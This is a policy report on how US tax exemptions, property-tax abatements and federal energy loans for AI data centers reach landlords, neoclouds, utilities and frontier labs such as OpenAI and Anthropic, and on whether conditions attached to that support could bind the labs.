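# Public support for AI data centers: how it reaches landlords, utilities and neoclouds, and whether its conditions can bind frontier labs

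## The companies between public support and a frontier lab

American governments support the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways. States exempt servers from sales tax, and counties and cities waive part of the property tax. Utilities and their regulators agree on special terms for very large electricity customers, and the federal Department of Energy lends to owners of power plants and grids. Much of the resulting capacity serves frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. But the legal recipient named in the tax agreement or loan contract is usually an intermediary: a developer that builds a site and leases it out, a utility, a power plant owner, or a neocloud, which is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips.

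This arrangement raises two questions. The first is how much of the support reaches the lab as a lower price (benefit pass-through). The second is whether a duty that a government attaches to the support can extend from the recipient to the recipient's customer (condition pass-through). Both answers depend on who owns each part of the infrastructure and who has signed a contract with whom.

### The layers beneath a trained model

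The land and the building are the bottom layer. A developer typically owns the building, and sometimes the land, and leases the finished space to a tenant for 15 or 20 years. Lenders finance construction because the tenant has promised to pay rent. Property tax applies to this layer, so local tax relief does too. The relief may be an abatement, in which a local government forgoes part of the tax for a set number of years, or a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), a negotiated sum that replaces the tax.

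Data centers get electricity from a utility or a plant owner. A utility supplies it through a service agreement under its large-load tariff, the published rates and terms for very large customers. A plant owner sells the plant's output at agreed prices under a power purchase agreement (PPA). Federal energy loans go to the companies that own the plants and wires. Some developers sell power as well as space. SB Energy, which is building campuses for OpenAI, lists leases and electricity sales among its sources of revenue in a description reproduced by Renaissance Capital.

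The buyer of the servers that contain the chips would ordinarily pay sales tax on them, so a state sales tax exemption benefits that buyer first. The buyer is often the cloud provider, which may be a neocloud or a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company, such as Oracle or Microsoft, that runs its own data centers). The provider installs the servers in its own building or a leased one, operates them, and sells the computing power under a cloud service agreement. In September 2025, CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at up to $22.4 billion. Under such a contract, OpenAI buys computing capacity without acquiring real estate or opening an account with the electric company.

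The lab is the last buyer in the chain. If it only rents computing power, it has no property tax bill for a county to reduce and no power plant for the Department of Energy to finance, so it has no reason to sign an agreement with either.

### Four chains

Real projects combine these layers in different ways. The table sets out four of them, from the longest chain to the shortest.

| Site | Landowner or developer | Tenant of the building | Cloud provider | Lab | Power supplier |
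|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nueces County, Texas | Hut 8 | Nvidia, reportedly | Lambda | Anthropic | Not named in the report of the deal |
| Abilene, Texas | Lancium (land); Crusoe and its financial partners (buildings) | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI | The grid, through a connection that Lancium secured |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | An OpenAI affiliate | None | OpenAI | AEP's network at first; new gas plants later |
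| Effingham County, Georgia | County development authority (land); OpenAI (campus) | None announced | None | OpenAI | Georgia Power |

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the $500 billion building program that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX. Lancium, an energy company, owns the land, secures the grid connection and manages the power; Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data center. Crusoe and Lancium (2026) described this division of labor when they announced they would repeat it in Childress, Texas, for an unnamed hyperscale customer. A $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure funds Abilene's eight buildings (Crusoe, 2025). The industry directory Baxtel reports that Oracle leases the buildings and runs the capacity for OpenAI, and that Oracle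 said in September 2026 that six of the eight were complete. The local property tax abatement, covered in the next section, goes to the developers' side of this chain, which is two contracts away from OpenAI.

The user of a site can also change. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene, and the same developer, Crusoe, began two buildings for Microsoft on adjacent land in the city, with their own 900-megawatt power plant (Fortune, 2026; Crusoe, 2026). A local government that wants its conditions to apply to whoever uses the chips has to write them to cover customers it may not know yet.

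Anthropic's chain in Nueces County is longer still, and the evidence for it is weaker. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bets $35 Bn On AI Computing With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* relays accounts by Reuters and the Wall Street Journal that rest partly on an anonymous source. By those accounts, Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing a roughly 350-megawatt data center, Nvidia holds the lease, and Lambda, a neocloud, sells Anthropic the computing power for $35 billion. Hut 8 disclosed only a 15-year lease, worth $19.6 billion over its base term, with an "investment-grade customer".

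Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this but do not confirm it. In its quarterly filing of August 2026, Nvidia reported about $20 billion of commitments under data center leases of roughly 15 years that it expects to reassign to third parties. The filing does not mention Hut 8, but the length and amount are close to those of Hut 8's lease. If they describe the same building, Nvidia is a temporary tenant, and a county that granted Hut 8 tax relief could see the tenant change before any model runs there. Nvidia also supports neoclouds by promising $36 billion for cloud services from AI clouds that buy its equipment, a commitment that shrinks as they find other customers, and by guaranteeing up to $3.5 billion of their data center leases.

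### The Ohio campus and Nvidia's guarantee

Labs rent through companies such as Oracle largely because those companies have better credit. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers, but lenders offered significantly better terms when a more creditworthy company signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which draws on reporting by The Information. In Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI will instead rent directly for 20 years from SB Energy, a SoftBank-controlled company that will build, own and operate the campus. Nvidia, the chip supplier, provides the credit there that Oracle provides at Abilene.

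Nvidia's August filing confirms that the company entered into guarantees in August 2026, capped at $105 billion in total, for leases to an OpenAI affiliate covering about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. The guarantees cover only "defined portions of lease and power payments", not the full cost of the site or all of the tenant's obligations. Each guarantee generally starts when its lease does, and the amount rises as SB Energy completes nine phases of construction, the first expected in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029. The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

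Nvidia's guarantee protects the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's continuing rent, according to people familiar with the deal who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (republished by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*). Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI*, describes how this works, based on an earlier Nvidia filing that calls the contracts residual-value guarantees. If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, Nvidia may take over the lease, have SB Energy look for another tenant, start a sale, or let the lease end. If reletting or selling the building brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia generally pays the difference, and OpenAI must then reimburse Nvidia. The $105 billion is therefore a ceiling on what Nvidia might pay after such a default. As of November 17, 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing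 under its guarantees, according to the newsletter writer Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*.

Nvidia's guarantee is private support, but the way Nvidia attached conditions to it is relevant to what governments could do. The guarantee helps the landlord borrow. In return, Nvidia secured a promise of repayment from OpenAI itself and exclusive use of Nvidia hardware at the site, with limited exceptions, which restricts what the tenant can install. Nvidia did not have to rely on SB Energy's lease to pass its terms on to OpenAI, because OpenAI was a party to the negotiations and had a reason to agree. A county that signs an abatement with only the landlord has no such promise from the lab.

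Public bodies do have a large part in the Ohio project, but sources disagree about how much of the campus is on federal land. The Department of Energy says it is leasing federal land at a former uranium enrichment plant to an SB Energy affiliate for the campus. SB Energy's notice to the federal Permitting Council places the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. The Journal places the campus partly on federal land. The location matters because the government can attach conditions to a lease of its own land, but would need another contract or a law to impose them on the neighboring private land.

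The federal government also has a role in the campus's electricity supply. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely over the utility AEP's existing network. Later phases need new plants, and Latitude Media reports, citing SB Energy's filing to go public, that the US government will own a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant beside the campus. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines, so according to the Department, Ohio households will not pay for them through their bills. The federal contribution consists of owning the land and the power plant, and how much of it is a subsidy will depend on what SB Energy or OpenAI pays to use each.

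### Labs that own their sites, and labs moving that way

Some companies that train frontier models do not need a landlord. Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, bought a data center site in southeast Wyoming from Crusoe after Crusoe had completed the site selection, approvals and power strategy. Meta has a 5-gigawatt project in Louisiana, and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's lab xAI under the name SpaceXAI, has 1 gigawatt of capacity at its Colossus data centers in Tennessee and Mississippi, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US*. Where such a company owns the site or buys the servers, it can receive the tax relief itself. The recipient and the model developer then belong to the same corporate group, so a condition on the relief can reach the developer directly or almost directly.

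Anthropic is further from owning its data centers. Early in 2026 it still rented its computing power from cloud providers, and The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* described its plan to lease data centers itself, with Google already acting as guarantor for one in Louisiana. By June it had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, according to a report in The Information summarized in San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. In September it signed a lease at a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus in Australia, whose developer is Zerra DC, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*. Under such leases, Anthropic deals directly with the landlord instead of going through a cloud company. It also continues to buy from neoclouds. Besides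 the Lambda contract, it has agreed to spend $45 billion on capacity from Nscale in West Virginia.

OpenAI has gone further. It had hoped to build its own campus in Milam County, Texas, while SoftBank wanted to own it. Under a compromise reached in January 2026, SoftBank's SB Energy builds and owns the site, and OpenAI controls the design, including the cooling and the grouping of chips. OpenAI and SoftBank also each invested $500 million in SB Energy. OpenAI received warrants, which are rights to acquire shares, and w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* reports that they were worth $5.5 billion at the end of June 2026. SB Energy will book their cost as a reduction in its lease revenue, so they are in effect a discount for OpenAI. Because OpenAI has a financial interest in its landlord, it can gain through its shares and warrants if tax relief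 makes SB Energy more valuable, even if its rent does not fall.

The clearest exception is in Effingham County, near Savannah, Georgia, where OpenAI is designing and developing a $20 billion campus and contracting directly with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts. In July 2026 the county's development authority approved a 50% property tax abatement for 15 years, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia* (2026) names OpenAI itself as the beneficiary. A local government has agreed to support a frontier lab with no developer or neocloud in between, so it could have asked the lab for any commitment the law allows. CBS News' *OpenAI is bringing a massive AI data center to Georgia* lists commitments on electricity costs, water, jobs and community spending, with an annual independent audit of whether OpenAI keeps them, but none on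 how OpenAI trains or releases its models.

Even here, OpenAI is not yet an owner in the ordinary sense. According to the Statesboro Herald's *How OpenAI project moved forward without public input*, the development authority has held the land since 2006, and a 2016 agreement made the Broe Real Estate Group and the railroad company OmniTRAX its master developer, with power to sign contracts on its behalf. When OpenAI announced the campus, it had not yet arranged the financing or decided who would build and operate it, according to BTW Media. If OpenAI raises the money by selling the buildings to an investor and leasing them back, the Effingham County project will have a landlord between the public support and OpenAI.

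## State and local tax relief for developers and neoclouds

Sales tax relief goes to whichever company buys the equipment, while a city or county usually negotiates property tax relief with the developer. One campus can have both, as the one in Abilene does.

Most states offer tax incentives for data centers. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, counted 36 that do. Reason Foundation's *Texas’ data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* (2026) counts 38 that adopted sales tax exemptions, including Texas. Texas is the most useful state to examine because its tax office publishes the names of the companies at each exempt site.

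### The Texas sales tax exemption

Texas's statute for large data center projects, as reproduced by FindLaw, distinguishes between the building's owner, the operator who controls access to it, and the occupant. The occupant contracts with the owner or operator to place equipment in the building, or have it placed there, and to use it. One company can fill all three roles. Any of the three can apply to the Comptroller, the state's chief tax official, but the application has to name the occupant.

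The applicants must commit to minimum levels of investment and job creation, which they can reach jointly. For an ordinary data center of at least 100,000 square feet, the FindLaw text requires $200 million within five years and 20 permanent jobs paying at least 120% of the county's average weekly wage. The exemption lasts 10 years, or 15 if the investment reaches $250 million. A "large data center project" needs 250,000 square feet, $500 million, 40 such jobs and a contract for at least 20 megawatts of transmission capacity, and its exemption lasts 20 years. Sites built for frontier labs easily meet these thresholds. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) puts the investment in the eight Abilene buildings at $47 billion, or 94 times the minimum for a large project.

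Once the Texas Comptroller certifies a site, the office issues separate registration numbers to the data center and to each qualifying owner, operator and occupant. According to the Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*, a registered company gives the seller an exemption certificate bearing its own number and the data center's, and the seller does not charge state sales tax. Each registered company therefore saves tax on its own purchases, and the state pays no lump sum to the project.

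Exempt purchases include servers, storage devices, network equipment, racks, software, cooling and electrical systems, emergency generators and electricity. Office supplies, most services and equipment rented for a year or less do not qualify. Servers on a longer lease can qualify, but those under an operating lease do not count toward the promised investment, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Qualifying Data Centers Frequently Asked Questions*.

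At the state rate of 6.25%, the exemption is worth $62.5 million on every $1 billion of equipment. The saving recurs because AI servers wear out or become obsolete quickly. Hong cites an estimate by the Tax Foundation, a research group, that a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment. The saving on electricity is smaller: a site drawing a steady gigawatt would spend about $438 million a year on power, at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, and save about $27 million in state tax.

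Large projects may also escape local sales tax, because their statute lacks the clause that expressly keeps local taxes in place for ordinary data centers. The Comptroller's guidance on large projects is inconsistent. One passage limits the exemption to the state's 6.25% sales tax, while another treats local tax as due only on items that do not qualify for the exemption.

A company that arrives after the Comptroller certifies a site can still join the exemption. It applies for its own registration number, which takes effect retroactively from the certification date, and can then request refunds of tax already paid. A lab that signs a lease two years after certification can therefore claim the same relief as the first tenant. If the site misses its targets, the Comptroller revokes all the registration numbers, and each company, including the lab, owes the tax on its own exempt purchases, with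 penalties and interest.

### Tenants, subtenants and cloud customers

A tenant can claim the exemption on servers it buys if it is the registered occupant. Each qualifying data center may have only one occupant, so a lab that just buys computing power from that tenant cannot claim the exemption. A big building can contain several qualifying data centers, but each needs its own 100,000 square feet and must meet the investment and job requirements separately. These rules suit a neocloud or lab that takes an entire building, but exclude most customers of a conventional colocation center, where many companies rent space for their own racks.

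The Comptroller's guidance also bars the occupant from subleasing any of the data center's real or personal property, which includes its servers. On a strict reading, a neocloud would break this rule if it leased particular servers to a lab, but not if it sold the lab computing as a service. The Comptroller has certified many sites where the occupant is Oracle or CoreWeave, which sell capacity to others, so the office apparently does not regard ordinary cloud contracts as subleases. The ban gives cloud providers a tax reason to keep their contracts with labs as service agreements, and a lab with such an agreement never has to register with the state.

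In Virginia and Arizona, colocation tenants can use the exemption for their own equipment in a qualifying data center that another company operates. A lab that installed its own servers in part of a building could benefit directly, without being the sole occupant of 100,000 square feet. A lab that bought only cloud services would still have no equipment purchase to exempt.

In Pennsylvania, the company that owns a data center site and the company that holds the tax exemption can be different. NorthPoint Development owns the site of Project Hazelnut, a planned campus in Luzerne County, but the state awarded the exemption certificate to Amazon as the operator, according to WPSU's *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption*. Hazle Township then refused NorthPoint's zoning application for the campus, and NorthPoint has appealed.

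Minimum commitments differ by state. The Virginia figures come from a secondhand source, San Angelo LIVE!'s *The San Angelo Data Center Will Qualify for a Huge Tax Incentive*.

| Program | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs | Who can use the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, ordinary data center | $200 million | 20 | Owner, operator and a single occupant |
| Texas, large project | $500 million | 40 | Owner, operator and a single occupant |
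| Virginia | $150 million | 50 | Operator and colocation tenants |
| Pennsylvania, county under 250,000 people | $75 million | 25 | Operator |
| Pennsylvania, larger county | $100 million | 45 | Operator |

### Frontier labs in the Texas register

As of November 24, 2026, the Texas Comptroller's register, *Data Centers in Texas*, lists one frontier lab, Anthropic, PBC, under its own name as the occupant of three large projects. OpenAI is not listed by name, but a company linked to it is. The table shows these entries with the Abilene buildings and one of Google's sites.

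| Registered site | Owner | Occupant | Operator | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher Barber Lake | Cipher Barber Lake LLC | Anthropic, PBC | Fluidstack USA II Inc. | Anthropic |
| Fluidstack Abernathy | FS AB LLC | Anthropic, PBC | FS AB LLC | Anthropic |
| Nexus Data Centers | Fourteen Nexus companies | Anthropic, PBC | Three Nexus companies | Anthropic |
| Milam County, phases 1 and 2 | MDC Building 1, LLC and MDC Building 2, LLC | Orion DC I, LLC | Milam County DC, LLC | OpenAI, through an affiliate |
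| Lancium Abilene I to VIII | Project companies, and Lancium at one site | Oracle America Cloud Services, LLC | Oracle and Lancium companies | OpenAI, as Oracle's customer |
| Roman | Google LLC | Design, LLC | Google LLC | Google DeepMind's parent |

Anthropic's registration lets it buy servers and electricity for these sites without paying state sales tax. It also gives Texas a direct legal relationship with a frontier lab that owns none of the three buildings. The register does not list what each company has bought, so Anthropic may be claiming the exemption on billions of dollars of servers or leaving the purchases to the operators. Anthropic's registration numbers at Barber Lake and Nexus end in "OC2", which suggests it replaced an earlier occupant at both sites.

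Anthropic will probably add more sites in Texas. Axios' *Anthropic considers Texas data center expansion* (2026) linked the company to at least three projects in Central Texas and cited a report that it was in talks to occupy a planned 2,842-acre campus in Bastrop County.

OpenAI's position in Milam County appears to be similar. Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate* identifies Orion DC I, LLC as an OpenAI affiliate that has leased both buildings on 15-year terms, guaranteed by OpenAI Global, LLC. OpenAI (2026) announced signing a 1.2-gigawatt lease with SB Energy. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists an OpenAI contact as the tenant of the first building, and Renaissance Capital reproduces SB Energy's statement that OpenAI is a customer there through an affiliate. Only Baxtel links Orion DC I to OpenAI by name, but the official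 filings are consistent with its account.

OpenAI supplies its own servers and accelerators in Milam County, according to Baxtel. If OpenAI's affiliate buys them, the affiliate receives the sales tax saving directly, and SB Energy cannot keep any of it. At Abilene, by contrast, Oracle is the occupant of the first eight buildings for tax purposes, and OpenAI benefits only if Oracle charges it less. Two more Abilene entries, IX and X, date from June 2026 and list the buildings' own project companies as occupants. These two buildings are probably the ones Crusoe is constructing for Microsoft.

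Google is listed at more than a dozen registered sites, sometimes as owner or operator. CoreWeave or one of its subsidiaries is the occupant at nine. Lambda and Nscale, the neoclouds with Anthropic contracts, have registered companies at other Texas sites, but the register does not list which customers they serve.

Other labs or their affiliates may be using company names that don't identify them. The Texas Tribune (2026) warns that public documents often name a developer or shell company instead of the data center's user. The register has several entries for companies such as Paile LLC and Polmer LLC, and the information in the applications is confidential. A search for lab names therefore gives only a minimum count of the labs that benefit.

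### Property tax deals and credits

Property tax can apply to real property (land and buildings) and to personal property (movable equipment such as servers). In an AI data center, the equipment is usually worth far more than the land and buildings. The state filing for OpenAI's first Milam County building estimates a construction cost of $470 million for about 549,000 square feet. Abilene's eight buildings average about 500,000 square feet and $5.9 billion of investment each. The sites differ, and a construction estimate may leave out some fixed equipment, but the comparison suggests that servers make up most of the value. An abatement that excludes servers may therefore waive only a small part of the tax.

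The value of an abatement also depends on what the county would have taxed. Loudoun County, Virginia, includes the equipment in a data center's assessed value, while Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, told WPSU that it assesses a data center on the value of the land, much as it would a warehouse. The same percentage abatement is therefore worth far more in Loudoun County.

**Abilene, Texas.** Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Abilene's city council had approved an 85% property tax abatement for Crusoe, which had to invest at least $2.4 billion of a planned $3.5 billion to qualify. A month later, the city's development corporation published a figure of $47 billion for what it expected companies to spend. That figure covers the completed eight buildings and presumably includes Oracle's servers, so it may not measure the same thing as the $3.5 billion. Still, the minimum in the agreement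 is only about 5% of the expected spending.

The agency expects Abilene to collect $22.6 million a year in property tax from the eight buildings over 20 years, or 32% of the city's property tax budget. If this is what remains after an 85% abatement on all the property, the full bill would be about $151 million a year, of which the city is giving up about $128 million. Crusoe (2026) defends its abatements by citing the same 32% and an expected 25% for Taylor County, and says the agreements create commitments that communities can hold it to. The percentages show that Abilene gains revenue even after the discount, but not how large a discount Crusoe needed.

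A June 2026 tax abatement agreement between Haskell County, Texas, and Crusoe covers servers, racks, generators and other equipment installed or used in the data center "by or for the Project Entity", the Crusoe project company that signs the agreement. Servers that this company buys clearly qualify. Servers that a tenant buys and uses for its own customers qualify only if they count as installed or used "for" the project company. A county has to settle that point in the agreement's definitions if it wants to know who receives its tax relief.

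In June 2025, officials in Milam County, Texas, approved a reinvestment zone, a step toward tax relief, for a $3 billion data center planned by SB Energy, but said they would not consider an abatement until the company had signed a tenant, according to The Real Deal (2025). OpenAI's affiliate signed its leases in January 2026. A county that waits for a tenant knows who will use the site, and on what kind of lease, before it makes an offer, and can ask the tenant to sign the abatement agreement too. The Milam County leases are triple-net, so the tenant normally pays the property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of rent.

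In December 2026 the commissioners of Callaway County, Missouri, unanimously approved tax relief for two Crusoe buildings of about 350,000 square feet each. KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* reports that the county is abating part of the personal property tax for 25 years and leaving the tax on land and buildings in place. The local school district had made that a condition of its support. Crusoe will make payments in lieu of the abated tax toward public services such as health care and law enforcement.

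Estimates of what Callaway County gains and loses differ widely. Crusoe's director of economic development put the revenue at almost $100 million over 25 years, but the county's cost-benefit analysis projects $227 million for firefighting agencies and nearly $500 million for schools. Crusoe's figure may leave out some of the taxes that the analysis counts. An opponent of the deal believes Crusoe will save more than $3 billion, which neither Crusoe nor the county has confirmed. The project still needs a road-use agreement and a development agreement, which the county hopes to complete before the new year. Those negotiations are the county's remaining chance to ask who Crusoe's customer will be.

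New Jersey is supporting CoreWeave's data center in Kenilworth with a $250 million tax credit. A credit reduces a tax bill the company already owes, unlike an exemption, which removes the tax on a purchase. The credit goes directly to CoreWeave, the neocloud, so a lab that rented computing power at the site would be one contract away from the public support, compared with two at Abilene.

### What the programs cost

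In 2015 the Texas exemption cost the state $5.4 million. In 2025 it cost more than $1 billion, according to ABC13's *Texas gave data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks*. That year the state forecast that it would lose $3.2 billion over the following two years. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in July that the Comptroller's office considers this forecast almost certainly too low. The office had approved 59 more certifications since the start of 2026 and expected to approve about ten more a month.

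Virginia, the country's largest data center market, loses $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion a year in tax revenue, according to figures relayed by San Angelo LIVE!. Ohio's exemption cost $1.6 billion in 2025, more than eleven times the original $136 million estimate, according to Associated Press figures cited by WPSU. Pennsylvania expects to lose nearly $1.9 billion over seven fiscal years, but its revenue department made that estimate when 12 facilities held the exemption, and 16 hold it now.

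Several of these figures are based on limited data. Pennsylvania's revenue department told WPSU that it has no direct way to track the losses and cited Ohio's reports as one of its references. Until 2021, Pennsylvania had a refund program capped at $5 million a year, and the state saw each claim because companies paid the tax and then asked for it back. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks subsidies, says the change to an exemption made the program less transparent. A Good Jobs First report cited by Hong found that at least 14 states do not disclose the revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, and that Illinois stopped publishing an annual figure in fiscal year 2023.

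Estimates for individual companies are even harder to find. Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry* lists the value of CoreWeave's 2023 exemption at Lincoln Rackhouse, a Texas site, as undisclosed. Texas names Anthropic as an occupant but does not publish how much tax the company has saved.

Some defenders of the exemptions would say these sums are not a cost. Many tax economists think a sales tax should fall on final consumers and not on the equipment that businesses use to serve them. On that view, exempting servers corrects a flaw in the tax, and the "lost" revenue is money the state should not collect anyway. Reason Foundation told a Texas Senate committee that the exemption is good policy because the best tax policy is "broad and consistently applied to all economic activity". The Texas program fits that principle poorly because it is open only to data centers that meet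 a size threshold and make specific promises about jobs and investment. Texas already grants the exemption in return for commitments, so a new condition would add to an existing bargain.

### The retreat of 2026

Rising costs and public opposition have turned several governments against the tax breaks. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community.

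In Texas, Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee and voted for the exemption in 2013, promised at a July hearing to file legislation in the next session to reform or repeal it. Governor Greg Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had also criticized the tax break or suggested ending it. The hearing gave critics more evidence, because the Comptroller had audited only 20 of 138 exempt data centers and found six in breach of their commitments. A repeal bill, SB 293, has since been filed. Reform could increase the state's influence over AI companies by making the exemption carry new duties for owners, operators and occupants, including Anthropic. Repeal would reduce that influence, because the state would have no new exemptions to attach duties to.

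Ohio and Virginia also have large programs. Ohio has reportedly halted applications for its exemption, but that does not by itself take the exemption away from companies that already have it. Virginia has reportedly introduced a tax on the electricity that data centers use. The tax can apply to existing data centers, but it leaves relief on servers in place unless the legislature changes that separately.

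Pennsylvania's exemption was probably still in force in early November, though reports conflict. *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (Corbley, 2026) reported in July that the legislature had passed a repeal in late June. WPSU's autumn report, which cites the revenue department for the 16 active certificates, describes the exemption in the present tense as open to companies that meet its thresholds, and mentions no repeal. The certificates alone would not disprove a repeal, since a legislature can close a program to newcomers and let existing holders keep their benefits. But WPSU's account is more credible because it is later and WPSU had contacted the department that administers the exemption. The July claim could refer to a bill that passed only one chamber.

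Some local governments have refused relief. In March 2026 the commissioners of Brazoria County, Texas, unanimously rejected abatements for a $3.5 billion campus planned by the developer Nightpeak Energy, according to The Real Deal's *Brazoria County rejects tax break for nearly $4B data center project* (2026). The industry's trade group warns that Texas could lose its place as the fastest-rising market if it ends the state exemption. But Nightpeak's campus was expected to go ahead without the abatements, so the effect of tax breaks on where companies build remains uncertain.

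## Federal loans to utilities and nuclear restarts

While several states reconsidered their data center tax breaks in 2026, the federal government increased its lending to power companies. In February the Department of Energy closed the largest loan package in its history, $26.5 billion for two utilities in Georgia and Alabama. By September it had also financed the restart of three closed nuclear plants, and Microsoft and Google had agreed to buy power from two of them. A frontier lab can benefit from these loans only as a customer of the borrower or of a company that buys the borrower's power.

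### How a Title 17 loan works

Title XVII of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 allows the Department to guarantee loans for energy projects. The Georgia and Alabama loans come under section 1706, which Congress added in 2022 for projects that reduced emissions or reused closed energy sites. In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act dropped the emissions requirements and widened the program. A project now qualifies if it replaces or repurposes infrastructure that has shut down, raises the output of infrastructure that still runs, or helps supply electricity when the grid needs it. The Department's new rules allow guarantees of up to a total of $250 billion through September 30, 2028 (Federal Register, 2025).

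A new gas plant for data centers can qualify on the last of these grounds. Under the 2022 version, it would generally have had to replace a closed facility and limit its emissions.

A company applies with a detailed plan, and the Department of Energy, consulting the Treasury, decides whether there is a "reasonable prospect of repayment". The Department can then issue a conditional commitment, an offer to lend if the company meets certain terms. The loan becomes binding at financial close. The Department now sometimes issues the commitment and closes the loan at the same time. It first did so for Constellation, the owner of the Crane nuclear plant, because of the company's strength as a borrower, according to the Department's *EDF Project* page on Crane.

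In the Georgia and Alabama deal, the Treasury provides the money and the Department of Energy guarantees repayment, according to Latitude Media. The lender is the Federal Financing Bank, which the Treasury supervises. The loan terms are in the SEC's *Financing*, a data page from the quarterly report of Southern Company, which owns both utilities. The bank will cover up to 80% of eligible project costs and charge 0.375 percentage points above what is presumably the Treasury's own borrowing rate. Georgia Power had borrowed its first $1 billion by the end of March 2026, at 5.041% interest.

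The borrower has to repay the full loan with interest, so the subsidy is much smaller than the loan. Its value to the borrower is the difference between the federal interest rate and the rate private lenders would have charged. On a $1 billion loan, each percentage point of difference saves the borrower $10 million a year.

If a borrower defaults, the Department repays the Treasury, and federal taxpayers bear whatever the Department cannot recover from the company. Their risk depends on what backs the loan. Constellation pledged its full credit and balance sheet, so it would still owe the money if the Crane reactor never ran. If a borrower's only asset were the plant, repayment would depend on the restart succeeding.

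The 2025 act also provided $1 billion for administration and credit subsidy costs, according to Power Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in DOE History*. Credit subsidy costs are the losses the government expects on its loans. The $1 billion is only 0.4% of the $250 billion ceiling, so the government can lend little to risky borrowers unless they cover the expected losses themselves.

### The duty to pass on the benefit

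An electric utility applying under Section 1706 must promise that it "shall pass on any financial benefit from the guarantee" to its customers or the communities it serves, according to the U.S. Code's *Energy infrastructure reinvestment financing*. The Department's rules require it to reject applications without this promise. Department officials said that passing on the savings is also a condition of the Southern loans, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power gets largest federal energy loan to aid data center expansion* (2026). The requirement places no obligations on the customers who receive the benefit.

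Data centers appear to count as customers, because the provision does not limit the term to households or to people the utility served before it borrowed. Georgia Power will deliver electricity to OpenAI's Effingham County campus in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. OpenAI will therefore be a direct customer of a borrowing utility for most of the loan's roughly 30-year term. Power Magazine reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft also have contracts with Southern's utilities.

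The utility does not have to give data centers a share, however. The word "or" seems to let it pass the benefit to communities instead of customers, and the provision has no formula for dividing the money among households, factories and data centers. Greg Beard, who directs the Department's loan office, describes the loans as a way to power data centers for AI without raising prices for everyone else. He also told reporters that his staff will check that each project lowers costs for ratepayers, "including projects related to hyper-scaler data centers" (Washington Examiner, *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*, 2026). A plant built for data centers can therefore use the loan, but Beard's test leaves open whether the data center's own bill has to fall.

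State regulators largely decide who benefits when a utility's interest costs fall. A regulated utility sets its rates to recover its costs, including interest, and the state's public service commission decides which costs it may recover and from whom. The commission can lower rates for every type of customer or lower them more for some than for others. A large data center with an individually negotiated contract benefits only as far as its contract allows.

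The loan's benefit is also hard to trace to a particular plant or customer. A former official of the loan office told Latitude Media that it does not much matter what a section 1706 loan funds, because the money is "all blended together under the umbrella of the utility". Cheaper debt on one plant could therefore benefit customers it was not built to serve, such as a data center that never uses the utility's dam, or households when the utility builds a gas plant for a data center.

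The provision that creates the duty sets no deadline and no penalty for breaking it. Enforcement depends on the Department's control over the loan and the state commission's control over rates.

The Department has repeated chances to intervene because Southern's guarantee covers many projects. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Review for the Plant Yates Units 8-10 Combustion Turbines Project* (2026), a letter to Georgia Power, describes the guarantee as financing for many projects over its life. In another letter, about upgrades at the Vogtle nuclear plant, the Department of Energy (2026) was still considering whether to include the project. Beard expects hundreds of projects over eight years and calls his office the "last gatekeeper".

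But his office's test, he told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, is whether customers will pay less than if Southern had borrowed privately. Almost any project passes if the federal interest rate is lower and the commission recognizes the saving. The test does not set how much of the saving each customer gets.

The loan terms can also require Georgia Power to prepay the full principal over one to five years, and Alabama Power over one to three years. If breaking the pass-on promise were a trigger, the Department would have a severe sanction, because the utility would have to replace billions of dollars of low-interest debt within a few years. The Department might hesitate to use it, since the customers it meant to protect could end up paying the higher interest through their bills.

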